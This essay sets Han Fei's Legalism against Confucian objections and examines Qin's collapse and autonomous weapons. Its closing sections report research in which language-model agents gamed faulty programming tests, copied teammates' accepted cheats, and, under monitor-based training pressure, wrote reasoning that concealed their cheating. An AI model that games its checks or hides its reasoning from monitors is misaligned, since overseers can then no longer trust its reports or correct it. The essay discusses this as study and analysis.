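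Han Fei uses three comparisons in this chapter to argue that a state should not depend on exceptional people. A starving man who waits for fine grain and meat will die before they come. A man drowning in the central states gets no help from the excellent swimmers of Yue, on the distant south-eastern coast. An average driver can cover a thousand *li* in a day without the skill of the legendary charioteer Wang Liang, if the state provides sound carriages and fresh horses every fifty *li*. Mencius had asked whether a man on the bank would break a rule to save a life, while Han Fei is concerned with how often that man would be able to swim.

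Han Fei's comparison with the average also appears in modern arguments, for example in the claim that an autonomous weapon need only behave better than an ordinary soldier. This is a sound way to compare two systems if it counts rare disasters as well as ordinary days. His figures of one in a thousand are only rhetorical.

### How many good people does Xunzi need?

Harris thinks Xunzi can answer much of this. As Harris reconstructs it, Han Fei's argument depends on the premise that government by virtue works only if most people become good. Xunzi believed that anyone in the street could in principle become a sage, but he didn't expect it to happen. He wanted ritual and music to regulate officials, and laws to control the common people.

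Harris explains this with a distinction from the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls. "Ideal theory" sets out the principles for a society in which everyone complies with them, and "non-ideal theory" deals with the society people actually live in. Xunzi's laws and punishments belong to his non-ideal theory. Sages would mostly not need them, though even sages would need some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

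Harris then has Han Fei ask what virtue adds to a code if most people will only follow the code. Both men would govern by published rules and would differ only about what the rules should say.

The answer Harris gives for Xunzi is that somebody has to write the code and keep it up to date. Xunzi's laws come from rituals that the sages developed because they held communities together, whereas nothing guarantees that Han Fei's laws will be good for anyone. Ritual only approximates what a good person would do, and law is a further step away from it, so the code needs people who understand its purpose and can correct it. This takes only a few people. A virtuous chief minister would do, if the ruler listened to him. Anyone who came to love ritual for its own sake would be a bonus, since he would keep to it even when breaking it paid. (Harris compares the process to learning to like raw oysters,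 which hardly anybody enjoys the first time.)

This answers the argument about arrows well, because Xunzi doesn't need a population of naturally straight people. It also weakens the argument from chapter 49, since a state with only ten honest men could put them in the ten offices that matter most. It answers chapter 40 less well, because Xunzi's plan still needs the right person near the throne in each generation, and an average king must recognise him while being advised by people who want the job for themselves or their friends.

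People of good judgement are also hard to identify. Han Fei observes in chapter 50, *Eminence in Learning*, that the Confucians had split into eight factions since their founder's death, each claiming the true teaching, and that nobody can bring Confucius back to life to decide between them. Harris grants that Han Fei could doubt whether the virtuous understand something that other people can't, but still thinks Xunzi's position survives. It does survive as an account of what good government needs, but "find the right man" is not much better as advice on how to get it than waiting for a swimmer from distant Yue to save a drowning man.

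Han Fei has a smaller version of the same difficulty. He wants the ruler to promote people based on their results, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't explain how to choose people for their first post, when they have no results yet.

### Can a government of rules adapt?

Han Fei accepted that laws should change when the reasons for them disappear. In chapter 49 of the *Han Feizi*, he tells of a farmer in Song who saw a rabbit run into a tree stump and break its neck. The farmer put down his plough to wait by the stump for another rabbit, and became the laughing stock of Song. Han Fei was mocking people who wanted to govern as the ancient kings had, but the story also applies to a ruler who keeps a Legalist law after its reasons have disappeared. In chapter 18, he writes that the sage doesn't care whether he changes old ways or keeps them, only whether they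 work.

Unlike an exception, a new law binds everyone from then on, so it avoids the resentment Shen Dao describes. Han Fei could welcome new laws while forbidding officials to make exceptions. New laws let the state adapt to slow changes, such as a growing population, but they don't help a woman who is drowning now. Somebody must also see that the law needs changing. In chapter 18 Han Fei says that the ruler must be "enlightened enough" to understand government and strict enough to act against the people's wishes, which is a lot to ask of the average ruler. He recalls that Shang Yang went to court behind a guard of spears and shields.

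*Legalism Reconsidered* (Smith 2024), a master's thesis that Harris supervised, argues that Han Fei can't solve this problem. Smith begins with Han Fei's admission that an extreme ruler can break the system, and counts nine such rulers in the traditional history between 2255 and 1122 BCE. This would mean a crisis roughly once a century, which is too often for a state with hostile neighbours. The count isn't convincing. Seven of the nine were sages, whom Smith includes because, Smith reasons, a sage rules by personal judgement and leaves a gap when he dies. Han Fei feared only the two tyrants. The earliest of the nine are legends, and none of them governed by Han Fei's methods, so their reigns can't show how often those methods fail.

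Smith then argues that a large state needs a large bureaucracy, which limits the damage a bad ruler can do because his whims have to pass through many offices. Smith draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who described a kind of authority that people accept because they believe in the legality of its rules. In its purest form, officials have fixed duties and salaries, answer to a superior, keep written records and don't own their posts. The Qin empire came fairly close to this. It had 36 commanderies, each with a governor, a military commander and an imperial inspector. The central government appointed and paid all three and could recall them. Han Fei never discusses bureaucracy in these terms, and Smith admits that the fit is an inference.

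The offices that slow down a tyrant also slow down everyone else. Smith argues that such a state cannot respond quickly to a flood or an invasion, and that nobody will step in without authority, because Han Fei would punish anyone who did. A defender might propose granting emergency powers, like those of dictators in the Roman republic, or making one minister fully responsible for the result under *xingming*. Smith replies that a bad ruler or an ambitious minister could also use any way round the offices.

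This seems too strict. A law can let a named official act alone for a limited time and make him account for it afterwards. Some officials will abuse this power, but a state may reasonably accept a few abuses so that someone is allowed to fight a flood. Such a law still depends on somebody judging correctly that an emergency has begun.

Smith's main historical example is the Chinese famine of 1958–1961, when local officials delayed or falsified reports and the central government did not act until millions had died. The false reports closely match Han Fei's fears about officials, but they are weaker evidence against rule by fixed standards, because Mao's government ran on political campaigns at least as much as on settled law. Smith credits much of the recovery to Zhou Enlai's provisions letting peasant families farm partly for themselves. Zhou seems to have revised the rules after seeing that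 they were killing people.

### Applying a rule and seeing past it

Xunzi said that without the right people, *fa* will be applied in the wrong order and will not meet changing circumstances. His statement combines the two premises of the Confucian objection, that people are needed both to apply rules and to see when a rule should not apply.

In the Warring States period, people had little reason to distinguish enforcing a law from exercising judgement, because the same official did both. A magistrate punishing a thief could also notice that the thief was a starving child. Han Fei wanted magistrates to enforce the law without exercising that judgement. He could never fully achieve this, because human officials can always delay, look away or lose a document, for kind reasons as well as corrupt ones.

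A speed camera measures a car's speed, reads its number plate and issues a fine without relying on an official to be brave, honest or alert. People still build the camera and choose the limit, but the law against speeding comes much closer to carrying itself out than Mencius thought any law could. The camera also fines a driver who is rushing a dying passenger to hospital. A more accurate camera would not prevent this, because the camera measured the speed correctly and the driver did break the limit.

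A driver fined by a machine can appeal, and a person can cancel the fine, but nobody can undo a drone's attack once it has dived on the radar it was built to find. The person the machine replaced might have applied the rule badly, out of fear or laziness, but he was also the last person who could have seen that this was the wrong time to apply it.

Engineers could try to build a machine that recognises when a rule should be set aside. It would then be doing what Mencius called *quan*, the weighing of circumstances, and people would have to ask whether it weighed them well, as Confucians asked about ministers. Han Fei would probably have trusted it no more than he trusted the keeper of the hat, who was punished for covering his sleeping ruler with a robe because that was another official's duty.

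## Does the fall of Qin show that the Confucians were right?

Qin took Legalist methods further than any other state, so Confucians have long treated its history as a test of those methods. Shang Yang began his reforms in 359 BCE, and Qin won most of its wars for more than a century afterwards. Between 230 and 221 BCE King Zheng conquered the six remaining rival states and took the title of First Emperor. He wanted his successors to number themselves down to the ten-thousandth generation, but only one took a numbered title. The First Emperor died in 210, a revolt broke out the next year, and in 207 the last ruler of Qin surrendered after forty-six days on the throne.

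### Jia Yi's comparison

The best-known explanation of the collapse is "Faults of Qin", an essay by Jia Yi (200–168 BCE), a young adviser at the court of the Han, the dynasty that replaced Qin. Jia Yi begins with Qin's rivals, who together had ten times its land, a million soldiers and many famous advisers, yet failed whenever they attacked it. Then Chen She, a poor farmhand whom Qin had conscripted, led a few hundred tired men against it, armed with "hoe handles and simple clubs" (in Riegel's translation in *A Journal of My Misgivings*). The empire fell apart, although Qin had lost no land and the pass that guarded its homeland was as strong as ever. Jia Yi concludes that Qin fell because it did not practise benevolence and righteousness, and because holding power is different from seizing it.

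He therefore concedes a good deal to the Legalists. Conquerors prize deceit and force, he says, and these had worked. He objects that Qin kept governing the same way after it had won. He thinks the Second Emperor had an excellent chance to change course, because the people were so worn out that they would have welcomed small mercies, as a freezing man welcomes a coarse jacket. The new emperor could have emptied the prisons, opened the granaries, cut taxes and stopped punishing whole families. Instead he resumed building his father's palace and made punishments harsher.

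A sensible Legalist could have adopted most of that list. Han Fei had also advised rulers to keep forced labour light, if only for their own safety. Jia Yi did not want to do without law either. *Jia Yi on the Law* (Sanft 2008) shows that he thought law embodied the emperor's actual power and could take precedence over ritual.

Sima Tan, who called the Legalists' approach a one-time policy some decades after Qin fell, thought that judging everybody by a single standard destroys the affection people owe their relatives and the respect they owe their superiors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with his verdict but for a more practical reason, which is that total mobilisation made sense while Qin had dangerous rivals and much less sense once it had none. Still, the policy had worked for 138 years by the time Qin unified China.

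Jia Yi and Sima Tan also wrote after Qin had fallen, and they served a dynasty that needed Qin to have deserved its fall. Xunzi made a similar diagnosis before the conquest. In Chinese Text Project's *Qiang Guo*, a chapter of the *Xunzi*, he compares a state to a newly cast sword, which can't cut a rope until it is polished, and says that ritual and righteousness are the polish. When Li Si, then his pupil, attributed Qin's victories to doing whatever was advantageous, Xunzi answered that Qin lived in constant fear that the other states would unite and crush it. They never did, and Qin conquered them one by one. Xunzi was right that Qin's power was fragile, but a ruler who relied on his opinion in 230 BCE would have been on the losing side.

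### Late for garrison duty

Sima Qian tells the story of the revolt in the *Shiji*, his history of China down to about 100 BCE. In 209 BCE Chen She and another conscript, Wu Guang, were marching north with nine hundred men to garrison the frontier when heavy rain made the road impassable at Dazexiang. They could no longer arrive on time, and Sima Qian writes that under the law they would all be beheaded. The two men reasoned that they would die whether they ran away or rebelled and failed, so they might as well rebel.

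Many people have concluded from this story that if arriving late carries the same penalty as rebellion, a late man has nothing to lose by rebelling. The story also makes Qin's law look too rigid to allow for delays caused by weather.

In 1975 archaeologists opened the tomb of a Qin county official at Shuihudi, in Hubei province. He had died in about 217 BCE, eight years before the revolt, and was buried with more than a thousand bamboo slips, many of them copies of laws. One law covers labour that counties raised for the central government, and its penalties for delay were mild compared with beheading. Qin set many fines in military equipment. Wakae (2014), a Japanese article on ranks and redemption in Qin law, cites other excavated documents that value three suits of armour at 4,032 cash and one shield at 384. A man who could not pay worked off his debt to the state at eight cash a day.

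| Delay | Penalty | Value in cash | Days of work to pay it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 days | reprimand | none | none |
| 6 to 10 days | one shield | 384 | 48 |
| more than 10 days | one suit of armour | 1,344 | 168 |
| failure to carry out the levy | two suits of armour | 2,688 | 336 |

The statute also cancels the levy if rain makes the work impossible. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether the fines were paid by the late labourers or by the officials who had sent them. If the labourers paid, a poor farmer who was eleven days late could lose nearly half a year, a harsh penalty but not a death sentence.

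Other Qin documents also show that lawmakers considered labourers' circumstances, at least on paper. In *Statutes on Corvée Labor in the Yuelu Academy Qin Dynasty Bamboo Slip Manuscripts*, officials had to send a labourer home for a funeral if his parent, grandparent, wife or child died, and he made up the lost days afterwards. In the growing season, they were to call on rich households first. Qi (2024), in a Chinese study of the labour levies, finds that counties needed approval from above to raise labour, and that they called up ordinary commoners only in an emergency or when there were too few convicts and men already serving their regular turns.

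However, Chen She's men were going to guard a frontier, and garrison duty may have had its own rules. According to Miyake (2019), a Japanese re-examination of Qin labour and military service, historians since the 1930s have usually distinguished a month of labour each year in a man's home county from a single year on the frontier. Under early Han law, a garrison conscript who deserted was to be cut in two at the waist, and the state seized his wife, children and property (Barbieri-Low 2022, *10 Types of Punishments and Associated Crimes in the Zhangjiashan Legal Texts*). But deserting is worse than arriving late, and another early Han statute only fined a man who ignored his call to the garrison for a week. Han commanders who missed a rendezvous in wartime did face death, a sentence the explorer Zhang Qian paid to escape in 121 BCE. Sima Qian may have had a military rule of this kind in mind,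 whether or not Qin applied it to conscripts delayed by rain.

Chen She may have exaggerated the penalty for arriving late. In Sima Qian's account, he hides a message in the belly of a fish announcing that he will be king, and sends Wu Guang out at night to cry the same prophecy in the voice of a fox. He also tells the men that even if they are spared, six or seven in ten will die on the frontier. Men who were certain of execution would hardly have needed so much encouragement. If they wrongly believed that the law condemned them to death for a delay caused by rain, Qin had failed at a Legalist aim, making sure that every commoner knew the law.

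The statutes weaken the claim that Qin fell because its rules were mindlessly rigid. They weaken Jia Yi's argument much less, because it depends on how much the state demanded of people. A man being sent to a frontier where most of his companions would die had enough reason to rebel.

### The heir and the eunuch

Bad luck at court may explain the collapse just as well as bad government does. According to Sima Qian, the First Emperor died while travelling, and Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao kept his death secret. They forged an order telling his eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself, and put a younger son, Huhai, on the throne. Zhao Gao persuaded the new emperor to stay out of sight so that his ministers would never catch him in a mistake. When a messenger reported the rebellion, the emperor had him arrested, so later messengers said the rebels were only bandits and that local officials had caught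 them all. Zhao Gao had Li Si executed in 208 BCE and drove the emperor to suicide the next year.

Han Fei could have claimed this as proof that he was right, since an attendant had taken over reward and punishment just as he had warned. But he had also advised rulers to see without being seen, and in practice an emperor whom nobody saw depended on the man who stood at his door. The emperor had also given his messengers a strong reason to lie by punishing one who told the truth.

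Zhang Han, Qin's best remaining general, also changed sides. He had won a series of victories over the rebels, but in 207 BCE he surrendered his army. Jia Yi accused him of using the army to bargain for a reward. According to an early commentator on the *Shiji* cited by Riegel, Zhang instead surrendered because he thought Zhao Gao distrusted the generals and because he expected either execution at home or defeat by the larger rebel army. A threat of death for failure makes a general fight hard only if he believes that success will save him.

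Historians should be careful with these details. Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, argues that Sima Qian and his father edited their sources to bring out two lessons: that rulers who abandon ancient practice come to ruin, and that Qin's leaders neither gave good advice nor took it. Tong compares the *Shiji* with the *Zhao Zheng shu*, a manuscript on fifty bamboo strips that looters took from a tomb and Peking University later acquired. In the manuscript, the dying ruler agrees that Huhai should succeed him, so nobody forges anything. Yet its writer blames Huhai just as firmly, repeating the line "King Huhai of Qin did not listen" after each of four speeches of good advice.

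Han Fei had allowed for one ruinous tyrant in a thousand generations. If the Second Emperor was such a tyrant, he came in the empire's second generation. Jia Yi had claimed that when Prince Ying succeeded him, even an ordinary ruler with mediocre ministers could have kept Qin's homeland. The Han historian Ban Gu replied that Qin was already past saving by then. He argued that even the Duke of Zhou, one of the Confucians' greatest heroes, could not have kept the homeland, and that it was wrong to demand it "of an orphan who ruled for a single day".

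### Walls, roads and conquered kingdoms

The First Emperor started a great many projects. Eno's *The Qin Dynasty* (2010) describes more than 4,000 miles of highways and a northern wall about 2,000 miles long, for which the general Meng Tian could recruit up to 300,000 men. The government moved 120,000 powerful families to the capital region, where it could watch them. It also sent settlers and magistrates as far as northern Vietnam, expanding the area under some form of Chinese control by perhaps forty per cent. Korolkov, who studies Qin's labour system, cites population estimates of 20 to 40 million for the empire. On those figures, the wall alone could have taken about one person in a hundred.

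In the encyclopedia entry *China, imperial* (2016), Pines connects Qin's strengths to its fall. Qin's bureaucracy was effective enough to draw on the people and resources of the whole realm, and it worked the people so hard that they rebelled. A less capable government could not have demanded so much of them. This counts against any Legalist who thinks that more control always makes a ruler safer.

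Qin's control was also patchier than its laws suggest. Tong (2024), in *State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, traces the collapse to persistent problems, including under-resourced local governments, poor communication between offices, and tension in the new territories. Records from Qianling, a remote southern county, illustrate the instability of local office. In Tong (2023), *Appendices for State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, the first eight dated entries for the county granary, from 221 to 218 BCE, name four different overseers, and five call the man in charge "acting". Some of these men may have been covering for colleagues who were travelling, but Han Fei's method of judging an official by his office works poorly if the officeholder keeps changing.

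The resistance of the conquered states is probably the strongest alternative to Jia Yi's explanation. Qin had destroyed them less than twenty-five years before, and many people still remembered them. Chen She declared himself king of a revived Chu, and within months rebels had restored most of the other old kingdoms. He died about half a year after the revolt began, and Xiang Yu, from a family of Chu generals, did much more to defeat Qin. Large Qin forces were far away on the northern and southern frontiers, so Zhang Han had to raise an army for Qin from convicts who had been building the First Emperor's tomb. Jia Yi's contrast between a million soldiers and a few hundred men with clubs is therefore unfair, because Qin eventually had to fight much stronger forces without most of its army.

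The people of Qin's own homeland don't seem to have joined the revolt, though they had lived under Shang Yang's system for about 150 years. They may have accepted it, grown used to it, or gained from the conquests. Mencius's account of submission by force fits the conquered states well, since they rebelled as soon as Qin looked weak. But people often rise against even foreign conquerors who govern mildly, so the revolt doesn't prove that the conquered states would have been content with a more virtuous emperor from Qin.

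### What the Han kept

Liu Bang, a minor local official who had joined the rebellion, founded the Han dynasty. When he entered the Qin homeland he promised to keep only three laws, against murder, injury and theft, and Sima Qian reports that the people were so pleased that they brought his soldiers meat and wine. Three laws were not enough to govern an empire for long, so his minister Xiao He, who had rescued the Qin government's records when the capital fell, drew up a new code largely from Qin's old one. The Han also kept Qin's household registers, its ranks, and its division of the country into commanderies and counties under appointed officials.

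The Han partly restored the older system of governing through relatives. In 213 BCE the scholar Chunyu Yue had urged the First Emperor to give land to his sons and brothers, warning that otherwise nobody would help him against a usurper like Tian Chang. Li Si replied by proposing to burn the books that scholars like him quoted. After Qin fell, Chunyu Yue's advice looked wise, and Liu Bang made many of his relatives kings. But Li Si turned out to be largely right about governing through relatives, because seven of the Han kings rebelled in 154 BCE and the court then took away most of the kings' power.

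Other changes moved away from the Legalists. In 167 BCE Emperor Wen abolished mutilating punishments, such as cutting off the nose. Under Emperor Wu (reigned 141–87 BCE) the Confucian classics became the official course of study for men who wanted government posts. The Han also gave up universal military service, and Shang Yang's ranks slowly lost their purpose. In 81 BCE the minister Sang Hongyang still defended Shang Yang and Han Fei in a court debate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the last major occasion when a leading statesman openly claimed to be their heir.

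Emperor Xuan (reigned 74–49 BCE) was criticized by his son for relying too much on officials trained in law. He replied that the Han had always mixed the methods of true kings with those of strongmen, and asked why it should depend on moral teaching alone. In 66 BCE he had ruled that the state would no longer punish children who hid their parents' crimes, which made part of Confucius's answer to the Lord of She a published rule.

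Sceptics have long described the Han and later dynasties as Confucian on the outside and Legalist on the inside. If the Confucian classics had no real influence on government, the four centuries of Han rule would be better evidence for the Legalists than for their critics. The edict of 66 BCE suggests that Confucian ideas changed at least some decisions, but it is harder to say how far they changed the law as a whole. *Confucianization of the Law* re-examines the idea that they did, recommends defining it carefully, and warns that tracing such changes requires both the traditional histories and the excavated documents.

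Qin was not purely Legalist either. In an inscription at Langye, on the east coast, the First Emperor called himself "sage, wise, ren, and righteous" and announced that everyone had received the gift of his virtue. He kept Confucians among his court scholars. The official in the Shuihudi tomb owned a handbook on how to be a good official, with advice on loyalty and kindness, and Qin's courts refused to hear a child's accusation against a parent. So Qin and the Han both governed by written standards and praised virtue, but the Han put much more effort into training officials in the Confucian tradition. Xunzi, who wanted a good code in the hands of educated men, would have approved of much of this.

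### How much one collapse can prove

If falling to an enemy refuted a way of governing, the Confucians would be refuted too, since Chu conquered Confucius's home state of Lu before Qin began its final conquests. Qin also won a long run of victories and grew stronger for more than a century, which is evidence against the claim that a state built on reward and punishment must soon fall apart.

The Sui dynasty, like Qin, fell soon after unifying China. It ended a long period of division in 589 CE, dug enormous canals, launched repeated failed invasions of Korea, and collapsed in 618. Its emperors were generous patrons of Buddhism and did not consider themselves followers of Shang Yang. The resemblance suggests that Qin might have fallen under any doctrine if its rulers had tried to do as much, as quickly, with people they had only just conquered. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they make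 it harder to blame the Legalists alone.

The evidence much better supports Jia Yi's narrower claim that a state organised to win wars needs to change once it has won them, and that Qin did not change enough. This fits Han Fei's own view that government must change with the times, which he illustrated by mocking a farmer who waited for a second rabbit. But for Qin to change, someone had to see that circumstances had changed and be able to tell the ruler. After 213 BCE, anyone in Qin who used examples from the past to criticise its policies risked death along with his whole family. Fusu, the First Emperor's eldest son, warned his father in 212 that his harsh measures were making the state unpopular. The emperor sent him to the northern frontier to supervise Meng Tian's work on the wall.

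## Do autonomous weapons give the control without judgement that Legalists wanted?

Qin's rulers could never fully rely on the people who ran their system. Conscripts rebelled, the best general changed sides with his army, and messengers learned to tell the Second Emperor what he wanted to hear. A drone that hunts enemy radars attacks the signals on a fixed list. It has no family or self-interest that could lead it to rebel, change sides or distort its reports.

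An autonomous weapon that applies a fixed standard comes close to what the Legalists wanted, because it does not need anyone brave, honest or clever at the moment of attack. Weapons trained on examples fit that aim much less well. The modern writers discussed here argue about soldiers and the law of war, so the comparison with Legalism is an inference from their arguments.

### A servant that cannot disobey

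Han Fei's officials all had their own aims. He approved of punishing the keeper of the hat for doing another man's job, but a punishment only gives people a reason to stay within their duties. Schieman (2024) compares two instructions in *LAWS and the Law*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). One tells a simple computer to write 0 and move its tape to the right whenever it reads a 1. The other tells a child to rinse a dish and put it in the dishwasher if the dishwasher is empty. The child may be punished for disobeying, but the computer has no way to disobey. Shang Yang had to govern people like the child, and he used penalties to make them behave as much like the computer as he could.

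The radar-hunting drone also lacks the motives that undermined Qin's system of rewards. Qin's soldiers earned land for taking enemy heads, and Ukraine's drone units earn points for hits, but the drone itself earns neither. It also can't use a war to build up an estate, as Han Fei accused Qin's chief ministers of doing.

### Machines and ordinary soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an influential case for autonomous weapons in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As Schieman summarises it, Arkin began with a US Army mental health survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, many of whom had permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Arkin reasoned that since soldiers often break the laws of war, even an imperfect robot would be worth building if it behaved better than they do. He thought it could, because it would feel no anger, fear or frustration and would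 escape some of the biases that distort human judgement. Engineers could also program it to be more cautious about harming bystanders, and give it better sensors and faster processing than a soldier has.

Han Fei argued in the same way when he told rulers to plan for an average king instead of waiting for a sage. Heller, a professor of international law, makes a more ambitious version of the argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat, where danger and uncertainty worsen people's biases and physical limits. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers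 "ever have or ever will".

Many people would reply that soldiers can feel compassion. Heller answers that soldiers don't need compassion to comply with the law, that anger and stress do more harm in battle than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad results. The king in Mencius who spared an ox but had a sheep killed instead is some support for the last point.

Some of the evidence about human error is strong. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) opposes autonomous weapons but cites a study which found that misidentification by people caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. A machine better at telling a farmer from a fighter would have prevented many of these casualties.

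However, the fact that humans set a low standard doesn't show that a particular machine meets it. Heller expects machines to meet it because sensors and AI are improving rapidly. That forecast may well be right, but an army has to buy from the weapons that exist now. Different soldiers also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a weapon shares the same fault, so a machine that does better on most days could do much worse on a few.

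Heller says the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons is that democratic governments will find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and also kill fewer civilians. But most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Writing the standard down

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force. Heller replies that autonomous weapons don't decide anything but "simply execute the targeting rules" that people have given them, so the person who chose the kinds of target has made the decision to kill. A Legalist would have liked this answer, because he too wanted the decision made once, in the rule. Since everything then depends on the rule, the Legalists' own tests of a good rule apply.

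Legalists wanted a rule that officials could write down and everybody could know. A radar-hunting drone follows a written rule. Its engineers can print the list of signals it attacks, a lawyer can read the list, and if the drone hits something else, investigators can look for the line that went wrong. But its operators cannot publish the list, because an enemy who knew it would change his radars. Qin published its laws so that people could avoid breaking them, while civilians near a battlefield usually cannot find out what would make a weapon mistake them for a target.

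A written list also suits some targets better than others. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from things that are military only for a time. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to ban those that a person can trigger as a target, partly because that person may be wounded or trying to surrender. In effect, it would allow these weapons only where a fixed list is enough and nobody has to assess the situation.

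Schieman explains why nobody can just write the law of war into such a list. Laws range from precise instructions to broad principles, and some permit while others forbid. They also use words whose meaning depends on a community's habits. For example, one article of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians, and how much this requires depends on what counts as reasonable.

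For Schieman, the hardest problem is that laws have to be read together. A 1907 rule against killing "treacherously" doesn't mention assassination, but the US Army interpreted it in its 1956 manual as a ban on assassination and on outlawry, the practice that critics of Ukraine's points scheme have in mind. Another rule protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns, armies have let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying wounded men, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier has to weigh the written rule, its purpose and his local orders against one another, which is close to what Confucians meant by weighing (*quan*).

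A Legalist might respond by rewriting the law to remove words like "reasonable". The law would then be easier for machines and soldiers to follow, but it would protect civilians only in the situations its drafters had thought of.

Engineers can also train a system on examples instead of writing a rule. To recognise a type of vehicle, for instance, they give a neural network many labelled images, and training adjusts the network until it can classify new ones, each with a confidence score. The weapon attacks when the score passes a threshold. People choose the images and the threshold, but no one writes down what makes a vehicle an enemy vehicle, so there is no rule to publish.

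Schieman applies this to the law. A machine trained on many examples of lawful conduct in war would not learn that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn a very similar rule. Because nobody can see how the trained system reaches its outputs, nobody could be sure which rule it had learned, and the difference might show only in a rare case. Schieman still accepts that if machines reliably complied with the law without representing it, everyone in a war might be much better off.

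Renic and Schwarz make a similar point against Heller's claim that weapons execute programmed rules. They call it "true but incomplete", because engineers train AI systems as well as program them. Frequent updates also make it harder to verify what a system will do. Heller does allow for unpredictable behaviour, and quotes a passage saying that such machines follow their programming even when nobody foresaw what they would do.

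That may be enough to make people responsible for the weapon, but it would not have satisfied Han Fei. A trained system is more like a skilled carpenter's eye than Han Fei's plumb line. Judging by eye may be more accurate, but other people can't see how the carpenter reached the judgement.

### Like cases and unlike ones

The Legalists also wanted like cases treated alike, and a hand-written rule does this well. The same signal produces the same attack every time, whoever owns the radar. But the rule also treats a radar next to a school like a radar in a desert, unless whoever wrote it accounted for schools.

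Trained systems are less predictable. Schieman describes them as good at cases that resemble their training examples but poor at generalizing, so that even a small change of setting can cause errors. This was a fair description of systems in the early 2020s. Newer ones handle unfamiliar tasks far better, and Schieman allowed that progress might come sooner than anyone expected. Even so, two scenes that look alike to a soldier may differ in some detail that changes the network's output, and its makers may learn this only when it gets one of them wrong.

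### Results that match the promise

Engineers can apply *xingming*, Han Fei's comparison of promises with results, to weapons more easily than he could to ministers. The maker states how often the weapon will find the right target, and the army can check this by repeating the same trial a thousand times. Unlike a minister, the weapon can't flatter or bribe the officials who judge it, but its manufacturer might still try to influence them in these ways.

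*Xingming* also forbids an official to do more than his job, and some wording that governments have discussed for autonomous weapons has the same aim. At the UN talks on these weapons in September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep a provision allowing only a human to change a weapon's target and mission parameters. A drone that left its area to destroy a more valuable radar would break this rule, however good the result.

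Developers often train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well. This makes a system better at scoring, but not always better at the job. Han Fei described a human version of this problem, in which a king liked slim waists and his subjects starved themselves to please him. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Coding systems, for example, have rewritten the test files that were supposed to check their programs.

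*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how this spreads. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are copies of language models working on tasks by themselves. The agents were solving programming problems, not operating weapons. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly hand in correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

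Agents working in teams could open a file listing their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. The rows below come from several experiments, most of them with one OpenAI model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
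| An accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, nothing on this one | 70% |
| No teammates' work on either problem | 32% |

When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. Without that statement, 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file cheated. The instructions still prohibited cheating, but agents mostly went by what the system accepted. This fits Han Fei's view that people attend to what a ruler rewards and ignore what he professes.

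He might have been more surprised that catching the cheats did so little good. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Rejection was not much of a punishment, since nothing happened to the agent whose work was rejected. The cheat also showed the others a method that worked. Warnings helped more. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. But most agents ignored a warning once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

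The results are also relevant to whether trained systems treat like cases alike. A line in a shared file changed the model from almost never cheating to almost always cheating, although the instructions and the problem stayed the same.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So the failure isn't inevitable, but this is awkward for a Legalist, because an army that wanted an honest system would have to pick one out, just as a ruler has to pick out a worthy minister. Reputations might not help much, since Vaid notes that in a different study another Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

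Armies should be careful about what they conclude from this, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A drone's recognition system doesn't read other systems' work and has no test file to rewrite. The findings matter more for groups of weapons that share information, or for any weapon controlled by a general-purpose language model.

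Stricter testing might not solve the problem. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch it cheating. When they added the monitor's assessments to the training reward, models under heavy training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Han Fei's ministers similarly hid their misconduct from inspection.

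### Who feels the two handles?

The Legalists' two handles, reward and punishment, cannot influence a finished weapon, because it has no desires or fears. "Reward" in AI training is a number that developers use to adjust the system, and it has no effect once they freeze the system's settings and release it. The two handles therefore act only on the people around the weapon, such as its makers, the commander who sends it out and the operator who switches it on.

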